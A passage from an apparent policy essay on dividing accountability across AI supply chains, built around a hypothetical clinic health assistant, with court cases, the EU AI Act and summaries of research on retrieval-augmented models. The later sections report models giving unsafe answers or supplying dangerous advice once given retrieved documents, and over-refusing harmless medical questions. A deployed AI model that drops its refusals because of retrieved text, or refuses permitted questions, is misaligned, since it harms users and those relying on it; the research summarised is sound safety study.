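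The requirement leaves agencies a lot of discretion. In the Office of Personnel Management's *Status Report* (2025), filed in May, the government told the court that it had not found any of the pages under review to be "significant". It cited 1996 guidance under which both significance and the adequacy of notice are "matters of agency judgment". It nevertheless promised at least two weeks' notice for four of the pages, partly "as a courtesy to the public". Evidently, a publisher that is willing to give notice can do so with little effort.

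The government planned to post the notice on the page itself, where a doctor would see it. But the clinics' software might copy the notice into the corpus with the rest of the page, and no employee would see it unless the software checked for such notices. To work for AI systems, an open publisher's notice would need a standard format that programs can recognize.

In July 2025 Bates ruled that the directives behind the removals were unlawful. The judge wrote that the government was still "free to say what it wants" but had to follow the procedures Congress had laid down, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Judge vacates Trump administration's removal of health web pages*. The agencies restored hundreds of pages by December, according to Public Citizen's *Federal Agencies Must Provide Access to Essential Health Information*, an account by the doctors' lawyers. Pages restored under the earlier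 order had carried a disclaimer calling some of their content "extremely inaccurate". The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* notes that the doctors lacked standing to challenge the disclaimer.

Supporters of a notice duty would offer any open publisher roughly these terms. The agency may change its position on acetaminophen, and may even be wrong, as long as it announces the change. The Act does not cover private publishers or volunteer encyclopedias, so the duty would be new for them.

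### Is a data feed a book or a component?

Courts have been reluctant to go further and hold publishers liable for what they publish. In the mushroom case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, the Ninth Circuit feared that strict liability would discourage people from sharing ideas. Putnam had bought copies of the encyclopedia from a British publisher and had neither written nor edited it, and the court held that it had no duty to investigate the book's accuracy. The injured readers argued that Putnam should at least have warned that the book was incomplete. The court disagreed because Putnam could not know what warnings to give without checking the contents, which it had no duty to do.

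That reasoning doesn't apply to a notice of change. An agency can announce that it edited a page on Tuesday without knowing whether either version is right. An American court might still ask whether the law may compel a publisher to announce its edits, but announcing edits is a smaller demand than guaranteeing accuracy.

In its *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021), the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result by a different route. On December 31, 2016, an Austrian newspaper recommended grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader kept it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The court held that a product is defective only because of its own characteristics, which include its presentation and use. The advice was a service and the newspaper was its medium, so the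 newspaper was not defective. The court added that liability for services should have its own legislation. The reader could still bring a claim on another basis, such as fault. *Product Liability for Information products*, an article in the *European Review of Private Law*, agrees with the result but not with all of the court's arguments.

In both cases a person read the text and decided to act on it. No one does this with a moderation score, which the clinics' software compares with a threshold. The score therefore works more like a component, such as the temperature sensor in a heating system. If the sensor's supplier switched from Celsius to Fahrenheit overnight, few people would call the new readings an expression of ideas. The supplier of a moderation service might object, with some justification, that its scores express an opinion about what is harmful. But the scale it uses to report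 that opinion is a technical matter, and changing the scale alone can make the system refuse a question it would otherwise have answered.

A feed of drug labels is harder to classify. If the feed has a separate field for the maximum daily dose, and software copies the number straight into an answer, that number resembles the flight data on Jeppesen's charts. The label's paragraphs on pregnancy, however, are prose for people to read. *Winter* cites a precedent that protected the publisher of the *Physician's Desk Reference*, a well-known book of drug information, after the book left out a warning about a drug.

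The changed default in the drug-label tool looks more like a defective component. Every label the tool returned was an accurate copy, but the fault was in how it selected them. Obloy and Sharetts-Sullivan similarly argue that a chart that correctly reproduces the government's information may still expose its maker to liability if the design misled the navigator.

The agency's web page is closer to a book than to a component. The clinics made it work like a component by connecting their software to it, and it would be strange if an outsider's engineering decision could increase the agency's legal duties. A company that sells a feed for programs to read has itself chosen to supply a component. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive draws a comparable line by treating a traffic feed as part of a navigation system but not treating information as a product.

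### The effect on free sources and corrections

Holding suppliers accountable could drive free sources away. A volunteer who maintains a list of drug interactions earns nothing from the clinics that use it and can avoid the risk of a lawsuit by taking it down. An agency that faced a legal claim whenever an edit disrupted someone's software might leave an outdated dose on its page, which could hurt more patients than an unannounced correction would.

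This is a good argument against making open publishers liable for content. It is a weaker argument against requiring them to give notice of changes, which they can do by recording what they changed. Wikipedia is written by volunteers and already keeps a public history of edits to its articles. The rule would need an exception for dangerous errors, so that a publisher could correct them without advance notice and announce the correction at the same time.

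Lawmakers could also exempt most free sources. The AI Act's written-agreement requirement doesn't apply to third parties that offer tools, services or components to the public under a free and open-source license, unless they supply general-purpose AI models. Recital 89 of the Act says developers of such tools should only be encouraged to document their work. A duty limited to paid services would be simple to apply, but it would have excused Cass, because NEDA paid nothing for Tessa.

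A notice duty for safety-critical services, paid or free, would have covered Tessa, but someone would have to decide which services are safety-critical. The readers in *Winter* proposed a similar limit, applying strict liability only to books of instructions for dangerous activities, and the court called it "illusory" because ideas are so often linked to action. A regulator's mistake about where to draw the line is less serious for notice, because a supplier would send some unnecessary emails, whereas a publisher wrongly held strictly liable could owe millions.

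A safety limit would still leave out many values-relevant changes. It would cover dosage data and self-harm scores, but probably not a renamed column or a classifier that starts blocking discussion of abortion. Even where the duty applies, a supplier can fulfill it and the patient can still get the refusal because nobody at the clinics read the email.

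## The case for dividing accountability along the supply chain

When a patient gets a refusal because nobody at the clinics read the moderation service's email announcing a change, every organization has a truthful excuse, but the patient still has no explanation. The clinics changed nothing, the moderation service gave notice, and the model developer's model wrote a good answer.

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described how computing creates the "problem of many hands". When many people contribute to a harm, "it may not be obvious who is to blame", because the most visible cause is often far removed from the decision behind it. Cooper and colleagues, who include Nissenbaum, restate the argument for machine learning and give several reasons why blame is hard to assign. A company may have no one responsible for every decision about a program. Separate groups of engineers write its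 parts, and some parts come from outside. The finished program also depends on other programs and on hardware, any of which may fail.

Ethics Unwrapped's teaching case *Therac 25* applies Nissenbaum's analysis to a radiation machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. Its manufacturer had reused software from an older machine, where separate safety hardware kept an error in the code from causing an overdose. The new machine lacked that hardware. The programmer, the engineers who relied on software alone and the operators who carried on past unexplained error messages all contributed to the overdoses.

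People who would divide accountability think that each organization in the supply chain should answer for its own part, and that it is a mistake to hold only one of them responsible.

### How far each organization can see

*Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) uses the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which an organization can't see the rest of its supply chain. An organization generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may be unable to find out about anyone further away. One of the paper's examples is a home thermostat that uses data from a national weather service, which collects readings from thermometers that other people own. The thermostat's maker knows the weather service, but probably doesn't know who looks after a thermometer on a particular hill.

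The clinics are in the same position with their drug-label tool. They know the company that runs it and may know that it takes labels from the FDA, but they have never heard of the manufacturer's employee who revised a paragraph on pregnancy. That employee doesn't know about the clinics either. According to Cobbe and colleagues, this undermines the usual method of managing risk, which requires somebody to know both how a component works and how people will use it. Often nobody knows enough about both. A deployer may learn of a problem only when its system behaves strangely, and may then struggle to find where in the chain the problem began.

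Firms along the supply chain, including model developers, deployers and other software firms, can each add standing instructions, known as system prompts, to the text a model reads, without seeing what the others wrote. In *Position is Power*, Neumann, Zafar and colleagues (2025) gave six commercial models descriptions of 50 demographic groups, either in the system prompt or in the user's message, to test whether the placement mattered. All six models showed more bias in describing people when the information was in the system prompt, and the gap grew with model size. The experiment didn't test quiet changes to a source, but it does show that text users can't inspect may affect how a model treats them.

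Some of the blindness is habit. Widder and Nafus (2023), in *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, interviewed 27 AI engineers from industry, open-source projects and universities. Many did not see the questions in ethics guidelines as theirs to answer, or did not think they could answer them. Engineers build AI systems from modules so that they can work on one part without understanding the rest, which also makes it easy to treat harm as the responsibility of someone earlier or later in the chain. We can't tell from 27 interviews how common this attitude is, but they suggest that telling everyone to "consider the harms" will achieve little unless somebody also specifies who is responsible for which harms.

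### Matching duties to knowledge and control

Cobbe and colleagues want the law to assign accountability according to who does what for whom and how much each contribution affects the outcome, but they offer no detailed scheme. Reed and colleagues are slightly more specific, naming four criteria: an organization's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm. The table applies the idea to the health assistant.

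| Organization | What it can know | What it can change | What it can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public health agency (source) | When and why it edited the page, but not who relies on it | The wording of the page | A dated record of edits, with the earlier text |
| Maker of the drug-label tool | Its own defaults and its direct customers; manufacturers' revisions if it checks for them | Defaults, selection rules and data format | Version numbers, new defaults and the origin of each label |
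| Moderation service | How its old and new classifiers score the same text, but not the clinics' threshold | The classifier, the meaning of its scores and its own cutoff | Release dates and comparisons between versions |
| Model developer | How readily the model follows retrieved text in tests | The model's training and the versions on offer | Test results, known weaknesses and retirement dates |
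| Clinics (deployer) | Who the patients are, which sources the assistant uses and what it told them | Sources, instructions and thresholds; whether the assistant runs at all | The sources behind an answer, and corrections to patients |

Reed and colleagues cite the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor, who argue that accountability makes sense only if one party has both the knowledge and the ability to control a risk. Hardly anyone in the table has both. The tool's maker knows that it changed a default, but it doesn't know that pregnant patients will read the result. The clinics do know that, but they don't know about the default. The duties in the last column exist to combine knowledge with control, since a supplier that discloses a change gives the clinics the knowledge they need to use the control they have.

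In the drug-label example, the tool's maker chose the new default and could have announced it, so it should answer for not doing so. The clinics could have specified a plain over-the-counter product in their request, so they should answer for relying on the default. If the maker had announced the change and the clinics had ignored it, most of the blame would move to the clinics.

Accountability divides differently in the case of the rewritten web page. The agency should be accountable for keeping a record of its edits, because any reader might need it. It should not be accountable for the assistant's advice, because it cannot see or change what the assistant does with the page. The clinics should be accountable for letting medical advice depend on an edit that no one had read.

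Duties can also shift from one party to another. Once the clinics work from a snapshot, the agency can no longer correct dangerous advice by editing its page, so the duty to correct it passes to the clinics.

European data protection law already works partly on this principle. Cobbe and colleagues describe decisions in which the EU's Court of Justice held that several organizations can be responsible for one chain of processing, each for the parts it actually influences. An organization can be responsible even if it has no access to the data or uses someone else's platform. The court also gives more weight to the facts than to the roles companies assign themselves in contracts. This matters for AI services because, as Cobbe and colleagues note, large providers often describe themselves as merely following a customer's instructions, even though they wrote the terms and control the technology.

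A rule based on what an organization can see may reward the organization for not looking. Reed and colleagues raise this problem about monitoring in general. A company that monitors closely collects evidence against itself and takes on a duty to act on it, while one that barely monitors can plead ignorance. For example, the tool's maker might stop checking whether manufacturers had revised their labels so that it would have no revisions to report.

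The usual approach is to ask what an organization could have found out at reasonable cost. Comparing old and new labels every night costs little, so the tool's maker should not be excused because it never did so. Regulators would have to do a lot of work to decide what is reasonable for every component, and the result would be less predictable than a rule that the deployer always pays.

### Failures that pass between components

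Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that some failures don't belong to any one organization, so they don't fit in a table with one row for each. They use "cascade" to describe how components act on one another's outputs, so that effects build up, cancel out or appear only in combination.

One example is a chatbot that a company provides to support its employees' mental health. An employee types that she feels overwhelmed. The software adds her recent messages about deadlines and late nights, and an outside service classifies the combined text as a mental health crisis. That classification triggers a crisis plan, which goes to a language model along with the other material. The model writes a therapeutic reply suited to a crisis. Although each component did roughly what its maker intended, the company ends up with a formal report on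 someone who was having a bad afternoon.

The health assistant could fail in a similar way. Suppose the agency adds an accurate paragraph about the signs of an acetaminophen overdose to its page. The model, which is supposed to rely on the page, includes the signs in its draft. The extra sentences raise the draft's self-harm score from 0.31 to 0.43, above the clinics' threshold of 0.40, so the assistant refuses to answer a patient's sensible question. The agency improved its page, and the moderation service changed nothing. Its classifier may be correct to score the new draft as more like dangerous text than the old one.

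The agency made the change but did nothing wrong. Only the clinics could have prevented the refusal, because only they could run the new page, the model and the classifier together. A scheme that divides accountability therefore needs a rule for failures that can't be attributed to a single supplier. The deployer is the natural party to answer for them, because it put the components together and can test the combination even if it can't inspect every part.

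Neumann and Singh doubt that such testing is enough. Testing the whole application may show that something went wrong but not why, and testing each component alone may find no fault. They want auditors to examine how the components interact as well, which would require access to more than one company's systems. Their paper is conceptual and has no data on how often cascades cause quiet changes in behavior. The table covers most cases if cascades are rare, but if they are common, trying to divide accountability will often leave it with the deployer.

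### A few suppliers with many customers

How well divided duties would work also depends on the number and size of suppliers, because a regulator can closely supervise five large suppliers but not five thousand small ones.

Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the shape of the supply chain in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*. Starting from 36 major model developers, they searched month by month for news articles, press releases and company blogs from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model extracted the relationships reported in these documents, such as investments, partnerships and the supply of models or data. After filtering, the network had 4,520 organizations and 37,472 links. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand against the sources and confirmed 45 in full. They could no longer check the sources for four of the others, and the last had one wrong label.

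Among companies in the network with established ties to one another, the best-connected 10 percent account for about 80 percent of the relationships. The figure is 85 percent for computing and hardware, and 71 percent for data, the least concentrated layer Cen and colleagues examined. When they counted only the supply of goods, services and access, they found 852 organizations up to two steps downstream of OpenAI. Cobbe and colleagues think an organization can usually see about two steps along the chain at most.

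One reason to place some duties directly on large suppliers is that one well-written notice could reach hundreds of organizations, including some that don't know they depend on the supplier. Financial regulators are moving in this direction. Reed and colleagues expect Britain to designate major AI providers as "critical third parties" by the end of 2026, which would give them governance duties similar to those of the banks they serve.

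The map shows much less about the sources that a system reads while it runs. Cen and colleagues count reported business relationships, so a company that announces many partnerships looks more important than one that supplies thousands of clinics without announcing it. Because the search began with model developers, coverage is best around them. If a clinic's software starts reading a government web page, no one reports it, so that link would not appear on the map. The data layer also includes companies that prepare training data, which don't affect the answers patients get from a deployed model unless someone retrains it. There may therefore be more small tools and free pages in use than these figures suggest.

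### How the EU AI Act divides duties

The EU's AI Act divides duties in a similar way for systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants. An assistant that advises individual patients on doses may also qualify, if European law treats it as a medical device that an outside body must assess. Most duties fall on the system's "provider", meaning whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A clinic that built its own assistant on a licensed model would be the provider, even though it did not train the model.

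Article 25 requires the clinics and their contracted suppliers to sign the written agreements on information and technical help discussed earlier. Under Article 12, the assistant must be able to log events automatically so that the clinics can identify risks, monitor the system and recognize substantial modifications. The clinics must keep these logs for at least six months. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as picking out faces in a crowd, where the log must include the database that the system searched. The clinics could perhaps comply without recording which version of the agency's page the model read, although they would need that record to explain a changed answer.

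Article 72 comes closer than any other provision of the Act to dealing with cascades. It requires the provider to collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, including, where relevant, its interaction with other AI systems. The moderation service's classifier is probably such a system, so the clinics would have to check more than the model.

A "substantial modification" is a change after launch that the provider did not plan for in its initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. It generally requires a new assessment. Most quiet changes to documents would probably not qualify, because the clinics can state in advance that the corpus will change daily. A new classifier that blocks warnings about overdoses is more likely to qualify. Under Article 25, a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system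 becomes its provider. A literal reading could make the moderation service the provider of a health assistant it has never seen. The rule seems meant for companies that rework someone else's product, and a court would probably be reluctant to apply it so broadly.

Organizations that use a high-risk system have lighter duties under Article 26. According to Reed and colleagues, they must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, ensure the quality of input data, monitor the system and keep logs, and suspend use if risks emerge. The duty on input data reflects the principle of divided accountability, because it applies only to the extent that the organization controls the data. Developers of general-purpose models must give companies that build on their models information about those models, a duty that has applied to new models since August 2025. Reed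 and colleagues point out that this information is generic. A developer can describe known biases in its training data, but it can't predict how a particular bank's use of the model will create risks.

Cobbe and colleagues criticized the draft Act because it could make a company that used a general model for a high-risk purpose responsible for how someone else had trained it, while placing no obligations on the original developer. The final text partly addresses this criticism. A company that takes over the provider's role can demand information and technical access from the original provider, unless that provider had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

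The high-risk rules do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, postponed them. The date for listed uses such as hiring moved from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027. The date for AI in regulated products such as medical devices moved from August 2, 2027, to August 2, 2028. The clinics' assistant would probably fall under the later date. Systems on the market by then are mostly exempt until someone changes their design significantly.

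Even after 2028, the Act will leave out most of the systems that people ask about contested subjects. Reed and colleagues note that it largely does not cover systems outside its regulated categories. An airline's chatbot is not high-risk, and neither is a general assistant that answers questions about abortion or immigration, although its developer may have duties concerning the underlying model. The Act also leaves out most open publishers. The agency has not agreed to supply anything to the clinics, and it would be odd to require a written agreement with the owner of every web page an assistant might read.

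### Who answers to the patient first

Lawyers for injured people have good reason to distrust divided duties. Suppose the assistant reports the wrong product's maximum dose after the default changes, and the patient damages her liver. The clinics tell her they relied on a reputable tool. The tool's maker says its documentation told customers to specify the product. The model developer says its model accurately repeated what it received. She has to sue three companies, or guess which one to sue, and they hold the evidence she needs. If the harm came from a cascade, she may find that each company performed its own duty and none owes her anything.

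The reply is that the patient doesn't need to see how accountability is divided, because one organization can answer to her in full and settle with the others afterward. According to a review on the legal site Jotwell of a paper by Cobbe and colleagues, the problem of many hands has already led people to argue for strict liability for algorithmic systems, or for enterprise liability, which makes a business bear the cost of harm its activities cause.

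Under Article 82 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, each organization responsible for any part of the damage from unlawful processing must compensate the victim for all of it. Whoever pays can then recover the other organizations' shares from them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive has a similar rule.

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between halting a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. Different organizations can take these steps. The clinics can disconnect the drug-label tool the same afternoon, but only its maker can restore the old default. The clinics can also compensate the patient before anyone has established who was at fault.

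This arrangement is most likely to fail when whoever compensated the patient tries to recover the others' shares. Suppose the patient's injury costs $90,000 and a court would assign two-thirds of the blame to the tool's maker. The clinics pay her $90,000 and ask the maker for $60,000. If the contract limits the maker's liability to a year's fees of $3,000, the clinics may get only that and bear the remaining $87,000. Such terms are common. Cobbe and colleagues observe that AI service providers use their contracts to disclaim responsibility for what happens through their services, while keeping the right to change or withdraw them. A small clinic has little power to remove the clause, so a law would have to restrict such limits to divide accountability in practice.

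Recovery also requires the clinics to prove that the default changed, when it changed and that it altered the answer, which they can't do without good logs and a way to trace the cause. Cooper and colleagues are fairly optimistic about tracing harms through machine-learning components, which they regard as a technical challenge that people can meet.

The clinics will usually recover nothing from an open publisher. A party that pays compensation can generally claim a share only from someone who was also liable to the victim, and the agency probably owed the patient no legal duty over an edit to a public page. Supporters of divided accountability can accept this, because the clinics chose to rely on a source that had promised them nothing. But for web pages, their scheme then has the same financial outcome as holding the deployer alone accountable, and the agency need only keep a record of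 its edits.

Many values-relevant changes leave no money to recover. If a new classifier makes the assistant refuse questions about abortion, the clinics owe an explanation to any patient who complains, even if they owe her no compensation. To give one, they need the right to demand an explanation from the moderation service. Without that right, they can only tell her that a supplier changed something and decide whether to keep using that supplier.

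## How much retrieved documents change a system's behavior

The clinics may argue that they tested their model carefully and could not have known how a changed page would affect its answers. Testing the model alone is a reasonable precaution if retrieved documents rarely alter what it says on sensitive subjects. If they often do, the clinics should have tested the model with its documents, because patients never use it without them.

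Most of the evidence comes from comparing a model's behavior with and without documents. The clinics need a slightly different comparison, between their assistant's behavior before and after the agency rewrites a page it reads. The existing experiments still give a rough idea of how much documents can change a model's behavior.

### When a document contains the answer

In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) put 346 harmful questions to five models that anyone can download and run. The questions covered subjects such as violence, fraud, weapons and self-harm, and each had an answer on Wikipedia. Every model received each question under four conditions: with no documents, with an article that contained the answer, with related articles that didn't, and with random articles on harmless subjects such as arboretums. The researchers supplied the articles directly because search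 software might have missed the article with the answer and made a model look safer than it was.

The table shows the percentage of harmful questions that each model answered correctly. Another AI model graded the answers and agreed with human annotators on 95 or 96 of the 100 sampled.

| Model | No documents | Document with the answer | Related documents | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
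| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 |

The difference between the two middle columns is the closest to what might happen if somebody quietly added a dangerous passage to a page that the system already read. Llama answered correctly 4.3 percent of the time with related documents and 41.3 percent of the time with the document that has the answer. The comparison is imperfect because the two conditions used different articles, usually three in one and one in the other.

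A correct answer to a harmful question can still be safe, so Indira Saravanan and Fraser measured safety separately. They ran three safety classifiers on every answer and counted it as unsafe if at least two flagged it. The rates were lower by this measure, partly because the classifiers passed many descriptions of historical events and nonviolent crimes, some of which they probably should have flagged. The classifiers also agreed only moderately, so the exact rates depend on the choice of classifier. But every model gave unsafe answers most often when it had the document with the answer. With related documents, Gemma, Llama and Ministral gave unsafe answers about as often as they did with no documents, or less often. Phi gave them slightly more often, and Qwen clearly more often.

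Random documents produced the safest behavior, but the models often declined because they could not find the information, not because the request was dangerous. Without documents, Phi refused one question about causing deaths and suggested where to get help. When given articles about gardening, it replied that they did not mention the subject. A model that declines only because the information is missing may answer once somebody adds it to a page the model retrieves.

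A deployer that chose between these models by testing them without documents would have misjudged Qwen. It was the third safest of the five in that test, but the least safe when it had either the answer or related articles.

### When the documents are harmless

An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, had already reported that a model can become less safe even when its documents contain nothing dangerous. They put 5,592 harmful questions to eleven models and used search software to find the five most relevant Wikipedia paragraphs for each question. The share of unsafe answers from Llama-3-8B, an earlier Llama model than the one in the table, rose from 0.3 percent without documents to 9.2 percent with them.

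Only 5.3 percent of the sets of paragraphs contained a harmful answer. When Llama-3-8B received a harmless set, it still gave unsafe answers 7.9 percent of the time. GPT-4o did so 11.4 percent of the time, compared with 3.6 percent without documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose only from 0.3 to 0.7 percent. Gemma-7B improved, but An and colleagues attribute this to incompetence, because it was poor at extracting information from documents and also refused 22 percent of harmless questions.

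The risks also spread to new subjects. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of sixteen categories without documents and in all sixteen with them, including misinformation and political campaigning. One request was for a politician's speech that would mislead the public. The software retrieved passages about why people deny climate change and how to respond to them, and the model turned this material into a speech promoting denial.

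*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (Yu, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar decline in systems that decide whether to search. Some of the test questions invited the model to apply a stereotype, for example about old people's memory. GPT-4o-mini refused 91 percent of these without retrieval, 84 percent when it could search Wikipedia, and 70 or 79 percent when it could search the web, depending on the software around it. An automated grader also scored the answers from 1 to 5, with lower scores for more stereotyped ones. The average fell from 4.28 without retrieval to 3.54 with Wikipedia, and to 3.13 or 3.37 with the web. Instructions to consider ethical problems before searching and answering recovered some of the loss but usually not all of it.

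In a further test with a small Llama model, most of the decline in safety came with the first document. Adding documents and search rounds made safety only slightly worse, and tripling the search's accuracy made little difference. On 250 harmless prompts, retrieval did not measurably change the safety of the answers.

### Why the studies disagree

The first two studies agree on the effect of documents that contain a dangerous answer. An and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 31.5 percent of the time when its paragraphs included one. The studies disagree about harmless documents on a related subject, which made most models less safe in An and colleagues' study but made only Qwen clearly worse in the later one.

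The most likely explanation is that the studies used different kinds of requests. The later study, by Indira Saravanan and Fraser, asked for specific facts and excluded requests to write harmful material. A model that relies only on the documents can't answer such a question if they lack the fact it depends on. An and colleagues included requests for speeches and guides, which a model can write without any particular fact if it complies. They also counted categories such as tailored financial advice, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser excluded all specialized advice.

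The studies also used different documents, models and safety classifiers. An and colleagues used five paragraphs that best matched the words of the question, while Indira Saravanan and Fraser usually supplied long opening portions of three articles, which may have been less closely related to it. Yu and colleagues changed more factors at once, because their systems came with instructions to search, fetch and summarize. No study has varied these factors one at a time, so how much each one matters is unknown.

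*Relevance as a Vulnerability* (2026) reports that web pages with safety warnings, disclaimers and counterarguments increased models' compliance with harmful requests, and that the effect was strongest when the page was closely related to the request. An agency that adds a warning to its page could therefore make an assistant more likely to help a user who wants to do harm.

Documents can also make a model too cautious. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025), in *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, paired harmless questions with sets of passages, many of which included harmful text. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4 percent of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7 percent. Llama refused more often as the number of harmful passages grew, and medical questions were among those it refused most. The same Llama model also answered many more harmful questions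 once it had the right article. A new paragraph about overdoses in a data source might therefore lead an assistant built on this model to refuse a worried parent's question and answer one from someone who intends harm.

### Contested medical opinions

In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied COVID-19 treatment, a subject on which sources took sides. Safety tests usually assume that everyone agrees on what a bad answer is. The researchers collected 1,117 academic articles from 2020 to 2022. Some promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine, and others followed accepted medical standards. Software identified words that tended to appear together, and a linguist interpreted the patterns as six viewpoints in three pairs. The researchers then chose the five most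 typical texts for each viewpoint, 30 in all.

Four models (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen2.5-7B) answered questions with and without passages from these texts. To measure the effect, Salari and colleagues converted the answers and the texts representing each viewpoint into vectors (lists of numbers), much as retrieval software does, then calculated the cosine similarity between the two. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and lower when they diverge.

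On average, the answers' similarity to the texts endorsing disputed treatments rose from 0.80 without passages to 0.87 with them. For the other five viewpoints, the average increase ranged from 0 to 0.10. With a second prompt that described the viewpoint and told the model to reflect it, similarity to the disputed-treatment texts rose from 0.76 without passages to 0.86 with them.

These numbers are hard to interpret. An answer that summarizes an article will resemble it even if the answer takes no position. The largest average increase under the ordinary prompt was for articles about the pandemic's effects on mental health, which few people would call an ideology. The paper's text also describes the change in meaning under the ordinary prompt as not significant, but its table gives a p-value of 0.00023, which would normally count as strong evidence. In the experiment, answers moved toward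 the retrieved texts, but a similarity score doesn't show whether a model changed its recommendation.

In one of the paper's examples, Gemini reversed its answer when the prompt changed, without any retrieved text. Under the ordinary prompt, it said that hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin was not an effective treatment. Under the prompt that described a viewpoint, it called the combination promising. The deployer writes that kind of instruction, so an investigator who attributed such a reversal to the retrieved articles would blame the wrong party.

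The effect of retrieved documents also depends on the deployer's other settings, such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026), in *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, varied the temperature while keeping the corpus essentially the same. Answers resembled the source texts most at moderate temperatures and less at low ones. The same changed article could therefore affect two deployers' systems by different amounts.

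### Newer models and changed collections

Many of the models in these studies are small or old. Indira Saravanan and Fraser avoided commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service. *Relevance as a Vulnerability* reports similar patterns in several leading commercial models, so the problem is probably not limited to small models.

Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, tested four recent OpenAI models, with their weights unchanged, on 50 harmful requests inside five systems built for scientific work. When they asked directly, without any trick, GPT-5.2 complied far more often inside three of the five systems than on its own, while GPT-6-Luna did not become more compliant in any of them. These systems add tools, instructions and repeated model calls as well as documents, so the increase can't be attributed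 to retrieval alone. The result for GPT-6-Luna suggests that developers can make a model's refusals more stable, at least for direct requests.

Newer models also differ in how closely they follow their sources. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a search tool that refuses to return results when it classifies a question as unanswerable from its collection. After such a refusal, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models usually declined to answer, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 tended to answer from memory. A deployer that switches between models from the same developer may therefore change how much its data suppliers influence the answers.

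None of these experiments altered a collection of documents while a system was using it. Ning came closest, by enlarging a corpus and leaving the rest of the system unchanged. The larger corpus had seven times as many shards, the equal-status blocks into which its operators had divided it. Ning asked a DeepSeek model 400 factual questions, twice with each corpus. Asking twice matters because a model may answer differently even when nothing has changed. Answers from different corpora disagreed in meaning 21.1 percent of the time, compared with 10.9 percent for answers from the same corpus. Only the difference, about 10 percentage points, is attributable to the corpus.

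On 40 of the 400 questions, the model gave one answer both times before the change and a different answer both times after it. Accuracy fell by only 1.5 points because some answers improved while others got worse, and many went from one wrong answer to another. A deployer that tracked only accuracy would have noticed little of this.

The experiment is also somewhat reassuring, because most answers kept their meaning even though, on average, only about one of the eight documents retrieved for a question was the same before and after. On a second set of 200 trivia questions, the excess disagreement was only about 2 points. An ordinary edit to one page is a much smaller change than replacing most of the retrieved documents. But answers to contested questions may be more sensitive than answers to trivia questions, particularly if the system relies on a single page.

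### How a document alters an answer

The simplest way a retrieved document changes an answer is by supplying new information, such as a dose, a warning or a dangerous method, which the model then repeats. This explains most of the large increases in the table and how the agency's new warning about autism reaches the patient. A change in emphasis can also alter the answer. *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?* (2026) notes that a model has to condense many retrieved facts into a few, and that nothing in standard training for retrieval penalizes an unbalanced selection. An agency could therefore shift an answer by adding five accurate sentences about one side of a dispute, without removing anything about the other.

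A second mechanism is the instruction to rely on the documents. Indira Saravanan and Fraser told their models to use only the articles supplied, which helps explain why correct answers almost disappeared when the articles were random. Models don't always follow this instruction. When An and colleagues supplied irrelevant paragraphs with harmless questions, Phi-3-Medium still answered 28.8 percent correctly, evidently from memory, while Llama-3-8B managed 0.3 percent. The exact wording may matter less for safety than one would expect, since the rate of unsafe answers was nearly the same when An and colleagues told models to use both the documents and their own knowledge.

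Retrieval may also weaken a model's tendency to refuse. An and colleagues suspect that developers mostly teach models to refuse plain questions, and that a request to summarize sources doesn't look enough like one. Once the model starts to answer, it fills gaps in the sources from memory. In the later study, for example, Qwen refused a question about a weapon when it had no documents. When given related articles, it first noted that they lacked the information, then supplied dangerous advice anyway. Yu and colleagues similarly suggest that retrieved text may lead the model to treat its job as combining information instead of judging a request, or that the instruction to search and answer may override the instruction to be safe. Longer input alone is not enough to cause the effect, since random articles made the models safer. These explanations are still hypotheses, because none of the three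 studies examined what happens inside a model when it stops refusing.

Accountability depends on which of these mechanisms is at work. If retrieval weakens refusal, it does so from the first day, before any supplier has changed anything. The clinics could have discovered this by testing the assistant with its documents attached, and they can't blame the agency for it. New information is different, because it may arrive long after the last test.

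### An experiment that would settle the question

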